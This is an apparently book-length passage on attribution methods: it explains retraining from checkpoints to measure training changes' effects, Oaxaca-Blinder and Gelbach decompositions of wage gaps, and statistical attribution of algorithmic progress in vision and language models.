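Since saved checkpoints cover only one path, measuring the effect of leaving something out usually requires new training. The developer doesn't have to start from the beginning, however. Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting History*, describe a method for testing whether particular pretraining documents cause a behavior:

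1. Choose test questions on which a checkpoint shows the behavior.
2. Search the data that the model saw since the previous checkpoint for documents that might be responsible.
3. Edit those documents. For example, remove the sentences in which "Paris" and "France" appear together.
4. Return to the previous checkpoint, restore the optimizer's internal state, and repeat that stretch of training with the edited data.
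5. Compare the new checkpoint with the original one.

Nadkarni and colleagues used this method to study how models learn facts and how they come to associate professions with one gender. To study the gender associations, they swapped the pronouns in documents that mention certain professions. Earlier researchers had mostly found correlations between the data and such behavior, but here the two checkpoints differ only because of the edits. The edits didn't fully account for the models' knowledge or biases. The search may have missed some relevant documents, and a model may have learned part of a fact before the stretch of training they repeated.

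The result is a leave-one-out effect at the next checkpoint, which may not last until the model's release. To find out whether it does, the developer has to continue training through all the remaining stages, so removing an early change takes more compute than removing a late one.

The chatbot team is in a better position than this suggests, because it already has the checkpoints of both its old and its new model. It can measure the leave-one-out effect of each of its three changes without any new pretraining:

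| Change to remove | Starting checkpoint | Stages to run |
|---|---|---|
| New reward | New model after fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning with the old reward |
| New fine-tuning set | New model after pretraining | Fine-tuning on the old set, then reinforcement learning with the new reward |
| New pretraining data | Old model after pretraining | Fine-tuning on the new set, then reinforcement learning with the new reward |

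These runs replace a stage with its older version instead of skipping it, so every model still learns the basic format before reinforcement learning. The model writes new responses during each repeated round of reinforcement learning, so the measured effect of an earlier change includes that change's influence on those responses.

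## Wage gaps: explained and unexplained parts, and the choice of reference group

When men earn more than women on average, part of the gap may come from differences in characteristics such as education and work experience, and part from different pay for the same characteristics. Separating these parts is like dividing a difference in model behavior between two factors that changed from one training recipe to another. A developer can train the mixed recipes, which change only one factor, but an economist has to estimate what women would earn if employers rewarded their experience at men's rates.

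Economists usually make this estimate with a method that Ronald Oaxaca and Alan Blinder published separately in 1973. *The Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition in Stata* (Jann, 2024) reports that each of their papers has more than 10,000 citations. The demographer Evelyn Kitagawa had published a forerunner in 1955 that doesn't use regression. It divides a difference between two populations' rates, such as death rates, into a part due to the populations' make-up and a part due to different rates within the same subgroups. Some authors now add Kitagawa's name to the Oaxaca-Blinder method, but *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa* (Oaxaca and Sierminska, 2025) points out that the two methods, though they share an aim, coincide only in special circumstances.

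### Deriving the two-part and three-part splits

The analyst fits a separate regression line for each group. Suppose that experience is the only characteristic, and write 1 for men and 0 for women. The average log wages are then

Y₁ = a₁ + b₁X₁ and Y₀ = a₀ + b₀X₀

Here X is a group's average experience, b is the group's return to experience (the rise in log wage for each extra year), and a is the intercept, the predicted log wage of someone with no experience. The equations hold exactly because a least-squares line passes through the averages of its data. Economists use logarithms because a small difference in log wages is close to the percentage difference in wages, so a return of 0.05 means about 5 percent more pay per year of experience.

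If women kept their experience but employers used men's pay formula, women's average log wage would be a₁ + b₁X₀. Adding and subtracting this number gives

Y₁ − Y₀ = b₁(X₁ − X₀) + [(a₁ − a₀) + (b₁ − b₀)X₀]

The first term is the explained part, the difference in experience valued at men's returns. The bracket is the unexplained part, the difference between the two pay formulas for someone with women's average experience. Men are the reference group in this version. Adding and subtracting a₀ + b₀X₁ makes women the reference group:

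Y₁ − Y₀ = b₀(X₁ − X₀) + [(a₁ − a₀) + (b₁ − b₀)X₁]

A three-part version starts from women's wages and lists the interaction separately:

Y₁ − Y₀ = b₀(X₁ − X₀) + [(a₁ − a₀) + (b₁ − b₀)X₀] + (b₁ − b₀)(X₁ − X₀)

With several characteristics, each product becomes a sum over all of them.

### An invented example

Suppose both intercepts are 2.0, men average 20 years of experience with a return of 0.05, and women average 12 years with a return of 0.03. This table gives the average log wage for each combination of experience and returns.

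| | Women's returns | Men's returns |
|---|---|---|
| Women's experience | 2.36 | 2.60 |
| Men's experience | 2.60 | 3.00 |

The gap is 3.00 − 2.36 = 0.64, so men's typical wage is about 1.9 times women's. The 8 extra years of experience are worth 8 × 0.05 = 0.40 at men's returns but only 8 × 0.03 = 0.24 at women's. The explained part is therefore 62.5 percent of the gap with men as the reference group and 37.5 percent with women. In terms of training recipes, 0.24 is the first-in effect of experience and 0.40 is its leave-one-out effect.

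The two results differ by the interaction, 8 × 0.02 = 0.16, which arises because men have more experience and also earn more for each year of it. The interaction is included in the explained part when men are the reference group and in the unexplained part when women are. The three-part version gives 0.24 + 0.24 + 0.16 when it starts from women's wages, but 0.40 + 0.40 − 0.16 when it starts from men's, so even the sign of the interaction depends on the starting point. Averaging the two explained parts gives the Shapley value for two factors, which here is 0.32, half of the gap.

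### What pay would look like without discrimination

Many economists have tried to settle the choice by asking what returns everyone would earn if employers didn't discriminate. If that return is b*, the explained part is b*(X₁ − X₀). The rest can be divided into what men gain and what women lose compared with the nondiscriminatory formula. Giesecke and Jann (2024), in *Decomposition Methods in the Social Sciences*, set out the main proposals for b*:

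- Men's returns. This assumes that women would earn what similar men earn now, so discrimination only lowers women's pay.
- Women's returns. This assumes that men would earn what similar women earn now, so discrimination only raises men's pay.
- The midpoint of the two, which Reimers proposed in 1983.
- An average weighted by each group's share of workers, which Cotton proposed in 1988. It assumes that pay without discrimination would be closer to that of the larger group.
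- The returns from one pooled regression on all workers that ignores their sex, which Neumark proposed in 1988 and Oaxaca and Ransom in 1994.
- The returns from a pooled regression that includes an indicator for sex, which Fortin and Jann proposed separately in 2008. This assumes that the indicator is enough to remove any effect of discrimination from the other returns.

Neumark supported his proposal with a model of employers who have preferences about whom they employ. Słoczyński (2018), in *Average Gaps and Oaxaca–Blinder Decompositions*, explains that the model identifies the nondiscriminatory returns if employers care about the ratio of men to women but not the number of each, so that doubling both numbers, for example, leaves an employer's satisfaction unchanged. Słoczyński finds no comparable theoretical basis for the choices of Reimers, Cotton and Fortin.

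The choice matters in real data too. *Decomposition Methods in Economics* (Fortin, Lemieux and Firpo, 2010) applied several of the proposals to American workers aged 35 to 43 in 2000, and Giesecke and Jann applied all of them to German workers. The table gives the explained part in log points.

| Returns used | United States (gap 0.233) | Germany (gap 0.205) |
|---|---|---|
| Men's | 0.197 | 0.090 |
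| Women's | 0.136 | 0.074 |
| Midpoint | 0.167 | 0.082 |
| Weighted by group size | 0.167 | 0.083 |
| Pooled, without an indicator | not reported | 0.095 |
| Pooled, with an indicator | 0.142 | 0.082 |

The American sample had almost equal numbers of men and women, so the midpoint and the weighted average coincide. The two countries' results aren't comparable, because the American regressions also included test scores, industry and other characteristics, while the German ones used only education and full-time experience.

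At men's returns, characteristics explain 85 percent of the American gap, and the unexplained 0.036 isn't statistically significant at the 5 percent level. At women's returns, they explain 58 percent, and the unexplained part is 0.097, about six times its standard error. Someone who reported only the first version could conclude that employers paid men and women with the same characteristics almost equally. The explained share varies less in the German results, between 36 and 44 percent for the two basic versions, and the interaction is too small to distinguish from zero.

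### The problem with pooling

In the German data, the pooled regression without an indicator gives an explained part of 0.095, larger than at either men's or women's returns. *Unexplained gaps and Oaxaca-Blinder decompositions* (Elder, Goddeeris and Haider, 2010) shows that pooling without the indicator systematically overstates the contribution of characteristics, compared with a regression that includes it.

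The invented example shows why. Suppose the numbers of men and women are equal, and experience has a standard deviation of 4 years within each group. Among workers of the same sex, an extra year of experience goes with a rise of 0.04 in log wages, averaged over the two groups. Men average 8 more years than women, and their log wages are 0.64 higher, or 0.08 per extra year. A regression that ignores sex fits one line to both patterns, with a slope of 0.06. The explained part becomes 8 × 0.06 = 0.48, although the 8 years are worth at most 0.40 at either group's actual returns. Because men have more experience, the regression attributes some of the pay difference between men and women to experience. As Giesecke and Jann point out, gender itself then accounts for some of the explained part.

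Adding an indicator for sex corrects this. The slope falls to 0.04 and the explained part to 0.32. The indicator's coefficient, also 0.32, is the unexplained part. Elder and colleagues recommend this coefficient as a single measure of the unexplained gap.

Słoczyński objects that the meaning of the coefficient depends on the relative sizes of the groups. In the invented example, a woman with average experience for women earns 0.24 less than a man with the same experience, and a man with average experience for men earns 0.40 more than a comparable woman. If nine workers in ten are men and experience varies equally in both groups, the coefficient is

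0.1 × 0.40 + 0.9 × 0.24 = 0.256

The average difference over all workers is 0.9 × 0.40 + 0.1 × 0.24 = 0.384. The coefficient gives men's gain a small weight although men are the larger group. If nine in ten workers were women, the two results would swap, even though nobody's pay formula had changed.

The problem appears in a study of American kindergarten children, about 14 percent of whom were black. In a regression that adjusted for family background and other characteristics, the coefficient for black children was a gap of 0.068 standard deviations in mathematics at the start of the year. Compared with white children who had the same characteristics, black children were behind by an average of 0.051. The average gap over all the children was 0.113, so using the regression coefficient as the overall average would understate the gap by 40 percent.

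Słoczyński reverses Cotton's weights to recover the overall average, applying the larger group's share to the smaller group's returns. This makes sense if each group's returns serve as the comparison for the other group, since most of the people who need a comparison are in the larger group, though the weights look odd if the aim is to estimate what employers would pay without discrimination.

### When the reference group reverses the conclusion

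In all of these wage examples, the explained part is positive with either reference group. *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?* (Quintero, Shreekumar and colleagues, 2026) examines when switching the reference group changes the sign of a part, so that the same difference appears to widen the gap with one reference group and narrow it with the other.

The explained part is the sum of the differences in characteristics, valued at one group's returns, so switching to the other group's returns can change its sign. With a single characteristic, this happens only if the characteristic raises the outcome in one group and lowers it in the other.

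The condition for the unexplained part is

−(a₁ − a₀) lies between (b₁ − b₀)X₀ and (b₁ − b₀)X₁

With one characteristic, this means that the two regression lines cross between the groups' averages. In the wage example, the lines cross at zero experience, well outside the range from 12 to 20 years, so neither part can change sign.

Quintero and colleagues illustrate a crossing with two invented groups of patients. Group H has better access to care and an average body mass index (BMI) of 25, and group K has an average of 27. Their blood pressures follow these lines:

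H: 110.4 + 1.0 × BMI

K: 100.0 + 1.4 × BMI

Average blood pressure is 135.4 in H and 137.8 in K, a gap of −2.4. The lines cross at a BMI of 26. At a BMI of 27, patients in H have a blood pressure 0.4 lower than patients in K, but at 25 theirs is 0.4 higher.

| Reference group | Explained part | Unexplained part | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| H | −2.0 | −0.4 | −2.4 |
| K | −2.8 | +0.4 | −2.4 |

An analyst who used only H as the reference group might conclude that better care had lowered blood pressure in H, while one who used only K might conclude that something in H had raised it. These are exact population values, so a larger sample wouldn't resolve the disagreement. Averaging the two results gives an unexplained part of zero, even though the groups' blood pressures differ at both BMIs.

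The main example from real data compares death rates for men and women in intensive care. In a subset of 816 patients with a moderately raised heart rate, the death rate was 3.5 percentage points higher for men than for women. The explained part was +2.1 points with women as the reference group and −0.7 points with men as the reference group. Most of the difference between these two figures comes from age. Men in this subset were 3.9 years older on average, and each year of age was associated with a rise of about 0.4 points in women's death rate but had almost no relation to men's. The men's greater age therefore explains about 1.5 points of the gap when women are the reference group and almost none when men are.

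Here the evidence that the reference group changes the size of the explained part is stronger than the evidence that it changes the sign. The standard error of the −0.7 is 1.1 points, so the true value could easily be zero or slightly positive. Quintero and colleagues also fitted four other kinds of model to data from the same patients. The sign changed again with logistic regression, but the explained part was positive with both reference groups for a neural network, a model built from decision trees, and TabPFN, a pretrained transformer for tabular data.

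Across 139 subsets of the intensive-care data, at least one of the two parts changed sign in 27 subsets with linear regression and in 76 with TabPFN, so the more flexible model didn't remove the problem. The counts fall to 2 and 19 when at least one of the two conflicting estimates must differ from zero at the 5 percent level. A hundred of the subsets were random samples of the same patients, so they aren't independent evidence.

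Census data on American workers give a better idea of how often this happens with earnings. Quintero and colleagues compared incomes by sex, race or place of birth within single states and industries. With linear regression, a part changed sign in 35 of 217 comparisons, and in 11 of those 35 at least one estimate was significant at the 5 percent level. For health insurance coverage, a part changed sign in 60 of 183 comparisons, and in 33 of those 60 at least one estimate was significant at that level.

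Quintero and colleagues also prove that if every return is equally likely to take any value between the same positive and negative limits, half of all possible combinations of returns reverse the sign of the explained part. That assumption doesn't fit wages well, because education and experience usually raise pay for both sexes. The sign of the unexplained part also cannot reverse when the group with the higher intercept has returns that yield more too, at both groups' average characteristics. This condition held in 182 of the 400 census comparisons but in none of the intensive-care subsets.

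### Choosing a question

Each number in the invented wage example answers a different question about what would happen if one thing changed.

| Question | Change in average log wage |
|---|---|
| How much would women gain from men's experience, at women's returns? | 0.24 |
| How much would women gain from men's returns, with their own experience? | 0.24 |
| How much would men lose with women's experience, at men's returns? | 0.40 |
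| How much would men lose at women's returns, with their own experience? | 0.40 |

A program that gave women eight more years of experience, without changing their returns, would raise their average log wage by 0.24. If a law had already given women men's returns, the same program would raise it by 0.40. An analyst who knows which of these policies a government is considering has a reason to prefer one reference group. Without that knowledge, the data give no basis for choosing between them, and Fortin and colleagues conclude that "There will be no right answer."

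Even when the question is well chosen, these calculations can mislead because they assume that one group's pay stays the same when the other's changes. Fortin and colleagues give the example of abolishing labor unions, which would probably change nonunion workers' wages too, so their present wages don't show what everyone would earn without unions. Similarly, a law that gave women men's returns might lead employers to pay men less, and the calculated gain of 0.24 would then be too high.

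In the comparison of death rates, Quintero and colleagues see no reason to regard either reference group as more natural, or even to think that the two versions answer different policy questions. Many published studies report only one version, but they advise analysts to always report both. Readers can then calculate the interaction, which for the American workers is 0.061, about a quarter of their wage gap.

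## Wage gaps: dividing the explained part among causes

The explained part of a wage gap usually covers several characteristics, such as schooling, experience and occupation, and readers want to know how much each explains. Many researchers start with a regression of log wages on sex alone, whose coefficient is the raw gap. They then add the characteristics, called controls or covariates, one at a time and credit each with the resulting fall in the coefficient. This is a sequential decomposition, so the credit can depend on the order in which the characteristics are added, as it does for training changes.

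Gelbach (2016), in *When Do Covariates Matter?*, criticizes this habit and proposes a replacement. An earlier version (2009) describes two reasons for adding controls in sequence. Some researchers want to show that a result is robust because the coefficient barely moves. Others want to account for the gap by measuring how much each control reduces it. Gelbach argues that the order of the controls can mislead in both cases, but especially in the accounting, and demonstrates this with the black–white wage gap in NLSY79, a long-running survey of Americans.

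*How much do Covariates Matter?*, a guide to the statistics program PyFixest, analyzes a similar example, using 4,165 observations of American workers from 1976 to 1982. Men's average log wage is 0.474 higher than women's. With six controls the difference is 0.410, so the controls explain 0.064, or 14 percent, of the gap. The guide adds the controls in two orders that differ only in the position of ethnicity. The last column gives the results of Gelbach's method.

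| Control | Credit with ethnicity last | Credit with ethnicity first | Gelbach's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education | 0.000 | −0.014 | 0.001 |
| Experience | 0.049 | 0.051 | 0.039 |
| Occupation | −0.019 | −0.019 | −0.016 |
| Industry | 0.016 | 0.014 | 0.018 |
| Year | −0.004 | −0.006 | 0.000 |
| Ethnicity | 0.022 | 0.038 | 0.023 |
| Total | 0.064 | 0.064 | 0.064 |

Ethnicity accounts for 34 percent of the explained part if it comes last and 59 percent if it comes first.

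### Gelbach's formula

Gelbach's method uses only the raw gap and one full regression that includes every control:

log wage = c + gD + β₁X₁ + … + βₖXₖ + error

D is 1 for men and 0 for women, and g is the gap that remains after adjusting for the controls. Because the regression includes D, the errors average zero within each sex. Subtracting women's average from men's therefore gives

raw gap = g + β₁ΔX₁ + … + βₖΔXₖ

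where ΔX is men's average of a characteristic minus women's. Moving g to the left gives the formula:

raw gap − g = β₁ΔX₁ + … + βₖΔXₖ

The fall in the coefficient equals a sum with one term per control. Each term is the difference between the groups in that control multiplied by the control's coefficient in the full regression, so the terms do not depend on the order in which controls are added.

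In the example, workers in the higher-paid ethnic category are about 17 percentage points more common among the men. Their wage advantage is 0.133 in the full regression, and multiplying the two gives a contribution of 0.023. If ethnicity is the only control, its coefficient rises to 0.227 because it also picks up differences in education, occupation and other characteristics correlated with ethnicity. Adding controls one at a time therefore attributes those differences to ethnicity if it is added first.

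The formula gives the year a contribution of zero because men and women are equally spread over the seven years. In the sequences, adding the year still moves the coefficient because it changes the estimated returns to experience. The wage advantage of workers with ten years of experience over those with one falls from 0.641 to 0.380 when the regression includes the year. Wages rose over the period while the same workers gained experience, so without the year, the estimated return to experience includes some of that general rise.

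The example also shows why a stable coefficient is weak evidence that the controls don't matter. Differences in experience widen the gap by 0.039, but differences in occupation narrow it by 0.016, so the two partly cancel. Poor measurement can also keep a coefficient stable, because adding an inaccurately recorded characteristic as a control removes only part of its influence. In *Poorly Measured Confounders Are More Useful on the Left Than on the Right*, Pei, Pischke and Schwandt note that researchers usually judge changes in the coefficient by eye instead of testing them. They recommend making the doubtful control the outcome of a regression, to test directly whether the groups differ in it.

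Gelbach's formula gives the same contributions regardless of the order in which controls are added, but the contributions still depend on the full model. If that model omits a relevant characteristic, the coefficients of related controls absorb part of its effect, and their contributions are wrong. The formula also uses one set of returns for both sexes, from a pooled regression with an indicator for sex. It therefore does not settle which reference group to use, and Słoczyński's objection about group sizes still applies.

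### Correlated characteristics and interacting changes

Order can matter in wage data even if no characteristic changes the effect of another. Suppose men's log wages are 0.10 higher than those of women with the same schooling and kind of job. For everyone, each year of schooling adds 0.05 and a professional job adds 0.20. Men average two more years of schooling and are 30 percentage points more likely to have a professional job. The raw gap is

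0.10 + (2 × 0.05) + (0.3 × 0.20) = 0.26

Now suppose that, among workers of the same sex, each extra year of schooling goes with a 10-percentage-point higher chance of a professional job, and professionals average three more years of schooling than other workers. A regression that includes schooling but not occupation then gives a return to schooling of 0.05 + 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.07. One that includes occupation but not schooling gives professionals an advantage of 0.20 + 3 × 0.05 = 0.35.

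| Method | Schooling | Occupation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schooling first | 0.140 | 0.020 | 0.160 |
| Occupation first | 0.055 | 0.105 | 0.160 |
| Average of both orders | 0.0975 | 0.0625 | 0.160 |
| Gelbach's formula | 0.100 | 0.060 | 0.160 |

When the two controls are added one at a time, the contribution assigned to the first includes part of the second's effect. Averaging each control's contribution over both orders, as a Shapley value does, gives results close to the true contributions here but not equal to them. Gelbach's formula gives the true contributions because the full regression has the right form.

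A balanced experiment on training recipes rules out this source of order dependence. Each change appears in half of the recipes with any other given change and half of those without it, so the changes are uncorrelated. In the invented table of eight recipes, a regression gives the new pretraining data (D) a coefficient of 11 points whether or not the regression also includes the fine-tuning set (F) and the reward (R). D's share of the gap still ranges from 4 to 20 points depending on the order in which the changes are added, entirely because the changes interact.

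Gelbach's formula can't resolve that disagreement. Every change goes from off to on between the reference and target recipes, so an additive regression would assign each one its main effect, and the three main effects don't sum to the gap.

Wage data can have both problems at once. Fortin and colleagues give the example of unions, whose effect on wage inequality may be especially large in manufacturing. The estimated effect of the decline in union membership between 1980 and 2000 would then be larger with the 1980 mix of industries than with the 2000 mix. A set of AI models can also have both problems if developers who adopted one change usually adopted another.

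### The omitted-category problem

Researchers often try to divide the unexplained part among characteristics too, by asking how much of it comes from different returns to experience, schooling or industry. These shares depend on which baseline the analyst chooses for each characteristic.

In the experience example, the unexplained part is 0.24 with men as the reference group. The intercepts are equal, so all of it comes from the difference in returns, 0.02 a year over women's average of 12 years. Suppose the analyst counts experience from year 10 instead, so women's average becomes 2. The intercepts are now the predicted log wages after 10 years, 2.5 for men and 2.3 for women. Their difference accounts for 0.20 of the unexplained part, and the difference in returns accounts for only 0.02 × 2 = 0.04. Changing the starting point has moved 0.20 from the slope to the intercept, with no change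 in anyone's pay.

The value from which a variable is counted can change the conclusion in real data. In a 2015 sample of German workers that Giesecke and Jann use for teaching, the unexplained part of the wage gap is 0.097. If schooling is counted from zero years, though nobody in the data has fewer than seven, men's higher return to schooling contributes 0.116, more than the whole unexplained part. Counting from 12 years, close to the average, reduces the contribution to 0.007.

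Characteristics such as industry have no natural zero, so the analyst has to omit one category from the regression and measure the others relative to it. The split of the unexplained part then depends on which category is omitted, a problem that Jones pointed out in 1983 and Oaxaca and Ransom examined further in 1999. Fortin and colleagues illustrate it with the 0.036 left unexplained at men's returns in their American data from the NLSY79. The table, calculated from their estimates, shows how the 0.036 splits for each choice of omitted category. The returns to other characteristics contribute almost nothing.

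| Omitted category | Intercepts | Returns to industry | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary industries, construction, transport and utilities | 0.128 | −0.092 | 0.036 |
| Manufacturing | 0.022 | 0.014 | 0.036 |
| Education, health and public administration | 0.004 | 0.032 | 0.036 |
| Other services | 0.048 | −0.012 | 0.036 |

The −0.092 in the first row is almost three times its standard error, so an analyst could report that differences in the returns to industry significantly narrow the gap. With a different omitted category, the analyst could report that they widen it.

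The explained part is less affected. Industry as a whole explains 0.017 of the gap whichever category is omitted, but a single industry's contribution can still vary. Manufacturing employs 23.7 percent of the men and 12.0 percent of the women. This difference explains 0.011 of the gap if the analyst compares manufacturing wages with those in education and health, but 0.004 if the analyst compares them with those in primary industries and construction.

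The fix Yun proposed in 2005 measures each category's coefficient relative to the unweighted average of all the categories' coefficients. This gives the same result as averaging over every choice of omitted category. In the table, the result is about 0.05 for the intercepts and −0.015 for the returns to industry.

The repair makes the answer unique by adopting another convention, which gives the first group of industries the same weight as other services. Yet the published figures imply that the first group employs about 9 percent of the women and other services about 43 percent. If the analyst used women's employment shares as weights, the contribution of returns to industry would be zero. Yun later acknowledged that "some degree of arbitrariness" was unavoidable. Fortin and colleagues add that such averages may have no simple economic meaning, and that results from different samples may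 not be comparable.

They recommend choosing an omitted category that makes sense for the question, such as high-school graduates in a study of education. Another option is to report the unexplained gap within each category, which the intercept column of the table shows. When these gaps are weighted by the number of women in each category, other services account for 58 percent of the total unexplained part and the first group for 31 percent. These figures don't depend on which category is omitted.

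### What a causal reading requires

Any of these splits can be arithmetically correct without measuring a cause. Fortin and colleagues give three assumptions that must also hold before the unexplained part can represent the effect of different pay formulas. One, which came up in the example of abolishing unions, is that changing one group's pay wouldn't change the other's.

*Overlapping support* means that every combination of characteristics found in either group also occurs in the other. A comparison of immigrants with natives violates it if the immigrants' pay depends on their age at arrival, which natives don't have. So does a comparison of 1980 with 2000 that includes computer jobs that didn't exist in 1980. In such cases, Ñopo's method compares only workers who have counterparts in the other group and reports separately how much of the gap comes from everyone else.

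*Ignorability* means that, among workers with the same observed characteristics, unobserved characteristics have the same distribution in both groups. It can hold even if ability affects both schooling and wages, as long as men and women with equal schooling have the same distribution of ability. The assumption can fail if men and women decide differently whether to take a job, because employed women may then differ from employed men in ways the survey doesn't record.

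Dividing the explained part among individual characteristics requires more than these conditions. Suppose each additional year of schooling goes with 0.08 higher log wages among both men and women, but schooling causes only 0.05 of that increase. The other 0.03 arises because abler people stay in school longer. If men average one more year of schooling than women, the explained part of 0.08 correctly measures the part of the gap that comes from differences in schooling and the ability that goes with it. But crediting schooling with all 0.08 would be wrong, because giving women another year of school would raise their log wages by only 0.05. To separate the effects of schooling and ability, the analyst has to assume that the unobserved characteristics are unrelated to the observed ones, or find another way to isolate the effect of schooling.

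The decomposition can also show a difference in returns that doesn't exist if the relationship between experience and pay is curved. Even when both groups have the same curve, a straight line fitted to one group has a higher slope if most of its members are on the steep part. Fortin and colleagues suggest reweighting one group so that its characteristics match the other's before fitting the lines.

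The unexplained part doesn't measure discrimination, because it includes the effects of any characteristics missing from the regression, which can make it too large or too small. Fortin and colleagues also doubt that being a woman has a well-defined effect in the way joining a union does, because nobody can assign or choose the "treatment". Developers, by contrast, choose which training changes to include. If they train models with recipes that differ only in those changes, any difference in average outcomes comes from the changes, so they don't need to assume ignorability.

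### Controls that are results of unequal treatment

Discrimination can also affect the characteristics that a regression holds constant. In the invented example with schooling and occupation, the unexplained part is 0.10. If employers had refused to hire women for professional jobs, the 0.06 explained by occupation would also result from discrimination, bringing its total effect to at least 0.16.

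*Causal Pitfalls in the Decomposition of Wage Gaps* (Huber, 2015) shows that the usual decomposition amounts to a simple mediation model, which separates effects that pass through an intermediate variable from those that don't. Sex is determined before birth, while education and occupation come later and may depend on it. The explained part is the effect of sex on wages that passes through education and occupation, but only if nothing unobserved influences both these variables and wages.

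That condition is hard to meet. Suppose employers promote women to management only if they are exceptionally able, then pay them 10 percent less than equally able men. If the women managers' greater ability raises their pay by about 10 percent, men and women managers earn the same on average. A regression that controls for occupation but not ability would show no pay gap among managers, even though the women face a higher standard for promotion and earn less than equally able men.

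Leaving occupation out avoids this distortion but discards useful information. A law requiring equal pay for the same job doesn't directly give women access to better-paid jobs, so a government needs to know how much of the gap arises within jobs and how much between them. Women and men may also choose different occupations for reasons other than how employers treat them. Fortin and colleagues regard a large contribution from occupation as a reason to investigate how people choose their fields of study and occupations.

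In *Targeting Mediating Mechanisms of Social Disparities with an Interventional Effects Framework*, Didden (2024) asks researchers to define the quantity they want before choosing a method. For the gender pay gap in western Germany, Didden distinguishes a mediation approach from two interventional ones, which estimate how the gap would change if an intervention altered the distribution of a characteristic such as occupation. This defines the role of occupation clearly, but estimating it still requires causal assumptions.

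Using only characteristics measured before people start work doesn't fully solve the problem. *Labor Market Discrimination and Racial Differences in Premarket Factors* (Carneiro, Heckman and Masterov, 2003) discusses a study by Neal and Johnson that controlled for ability, as measured by tests in the teenage years. Controlling for ability removed the wage gaps between young white adults and every minority group except black men, for whom it removed 70 percent of the gap. Critics replied that minority children and their parents may expect employers to reward their skills unfairly, and so may invest less in acquiring them. The test scores would then already reflect expected discrimination.

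### The American gender gap with and without occupation

Blau and Kahn (2017), in *The Gender Wage Gap*, examined wages from 1980 to 2010 using the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, which has followed American families since 1968. The gap shrank considerably, but much more slowly among the highest-paid workers. For 2010, a regression with education, experience, race and region explained about 15 percent of the gap in log wages. Adding occupation, industry and union coverage raised the explained share to about 62 percent.

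About 85 percent of the gap remains between men and women with similar education and experience, partly because they work in different jobs. About 38 percent remains after adjusting for jobs too. Attributing that 38 percent to discrimination requires assuming that discrimination doesn't affect which jobs women hold and that the regression leaves out nothing else that matters.

Blau and Kahn combine their regressions with a survey of other research, including experiments, and conclude that differences in occupation and industry remain important and that discrimination can't be ruled out. Education and experience had become relatively unimportant overall by 2010, but interruptions in women's careers and shorter hours still mattered in highly skilled occupations. Psychological traits accounted for a small to moderate part of the gap, considerably less than occupation and industry.

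How a study measures experience can change how much of the wage gap experience appears to explain. The NLSY79 recorded work experience over people's lives, and in its data for 2000, Fortin and colleagues attribute 0.137 of the 0.233 gap, or 59 percent, to experience. Those workers were all between 35 and 43, so the result isn't directly comparable with Blau and Kahn's. But Huber and Solovyeva (2020), in *On the Sensitivity of Wage Gap Decompositions*, found the same kind of sensitivity within the NLSY79, where workers' current characteristics explained less of the gap alone than when combined with their histories. They also applied five methods with different assumptions about unobserved influences, selection into employment and the shape of the relationships. Because the sizes of the explained and unexplained parts generally varied across the methods, Huber and Solovyeva urge caution in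 using the results for policy.

### How economists report a split

Economists have not agreed on one correct split, but methodologists have settled on several ways to make a result easier to check. Analysts can fit the full regression once and divide its explained part with Gelbach's formula, which avoids choosing an order for adding the variables. They can also report results for both reference groups, and with and without controls, such as occupation, that unequal treatment may affect. Finally, they can report unexplained gaps within categories, so that the results do not depend on an arbitrary zero.

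The contributions of closely related variables are best reported as a sum. In the German sample, Giesecke and Jann include years of full-time experience and the square of that number, because the benefit of another year declines over a career. The two terms contribute 0.336 and −0.178 to the explained part. A person can't gain experience without changing its square, so neither number means much by itself, and Giesecke and Jann report their sum of 0.159. Schooling contributes −0.024 because the women have slightly more of it than the men, so giving both sexes the same schooling would widen the gap.

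Researchers long reported decompositions without standard errors, and early formulas for them treated the groups' average characteristics as exact. The variance of a contribution bΔX is approximately

(ΔX)² × Var(b) + b² × Var(ΔX)

and the early formulas left out the second term. For schooling in the German sample, the difference between men and women is only a quarter of a year, so its sampling error matters much more than the error in the return to schooling. Omitting the second term would give a standard error of 0.0008, while the full formula gives 0.0069.

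## Statistical attribution across models already released

Experiments on training recipes mostly use small models, because every mixed recipe needs its own training run. Statistical attribution needs no new training runs, because it uses published test scores for existing models. Analysts fit an equation that predicts these scores from each model's size, amount of training data and release date. They then use the equation to predict what mixed recipes would have scored, and divide the predicted gap between two real models among the factors, usually with Shapley values.

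The factors are broad, such as more compute or better methods, because developers rarely publish enough detail to define narrower ones. Release date is usually the proxy for better methods. If newer models outperform older ones of the same size trained on the same amount of data, release date accounts for the difference in the equation.

### Image classifiers

Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, used this approach on models that classify ImageNet photographs. Their equation predicts accuracy as a product:

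accuracy = σ(C) × σ(D)

C = 0.889 + 0.159 × (year − 2012) + 0.154 × log(compute)

D = 1.783 + 0.019 × (year − 2012) + 0.063 × log(data)

The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) keeps each part between 0 and 1. Compute and data are multiples of the amounts used for AlexNet, a network from 2012. Erdil and Besiroglu averaged over all six possible orders of the three factors (year, compute and data).

Between AlexNet and ViT-H/14, a large vision Transformer, they attribute 44 percent of the improvement to algorithms, 44 percent to compute and 12 percent to data. The algorithms' share ranges from 25 to 71 percent across the 11 pairs of models they compared and is generally higher for pairs that start with AlexNet.

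The shares hardly change if the analyst divides the log-odds of accuracy instead of accuracy itself, but this doesn't test the equation because both versions use the same fitted coefficients. Erdil and Besiroglu found that very different coefficients could fit the data about equally well, and had to add prior assumptions to keep the estimated effect of data realistic.

### Language models from 2012 to 2023

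Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, extended the approach to text. They collected more than 400 models, of which 231 had the necessary information, and used their published loss on Wikipedia articles and on the Penn Treebank, an older collection of text. After comparing about 90 versions of the equation, they chose one that can be written as

loss = a × N^(−0.068) × e^(−0.004t) + b × D^(−0.040) × e^(−0.036t)

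N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens and t is time in years. The constants a and b depend on the test. The first term is the loss from limited model size, and the second is the loss from limited data. Progress in methods shrinks both terms over time, as if the model had more parameters and more data than it does.

This gives four factors. The table shows their Shapley shares for some of the published pairs, in percent.

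| Models compared | More parameters | More data | Better use of parameters | Better use of data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN (2012) to LSTM (2016) | 12.7 | 46.5 | 4.9 | 35.9 |
| LSTM (2016) to Transformer (2018) | 79.3 | 0.0 | 2.7 | 18.1 |
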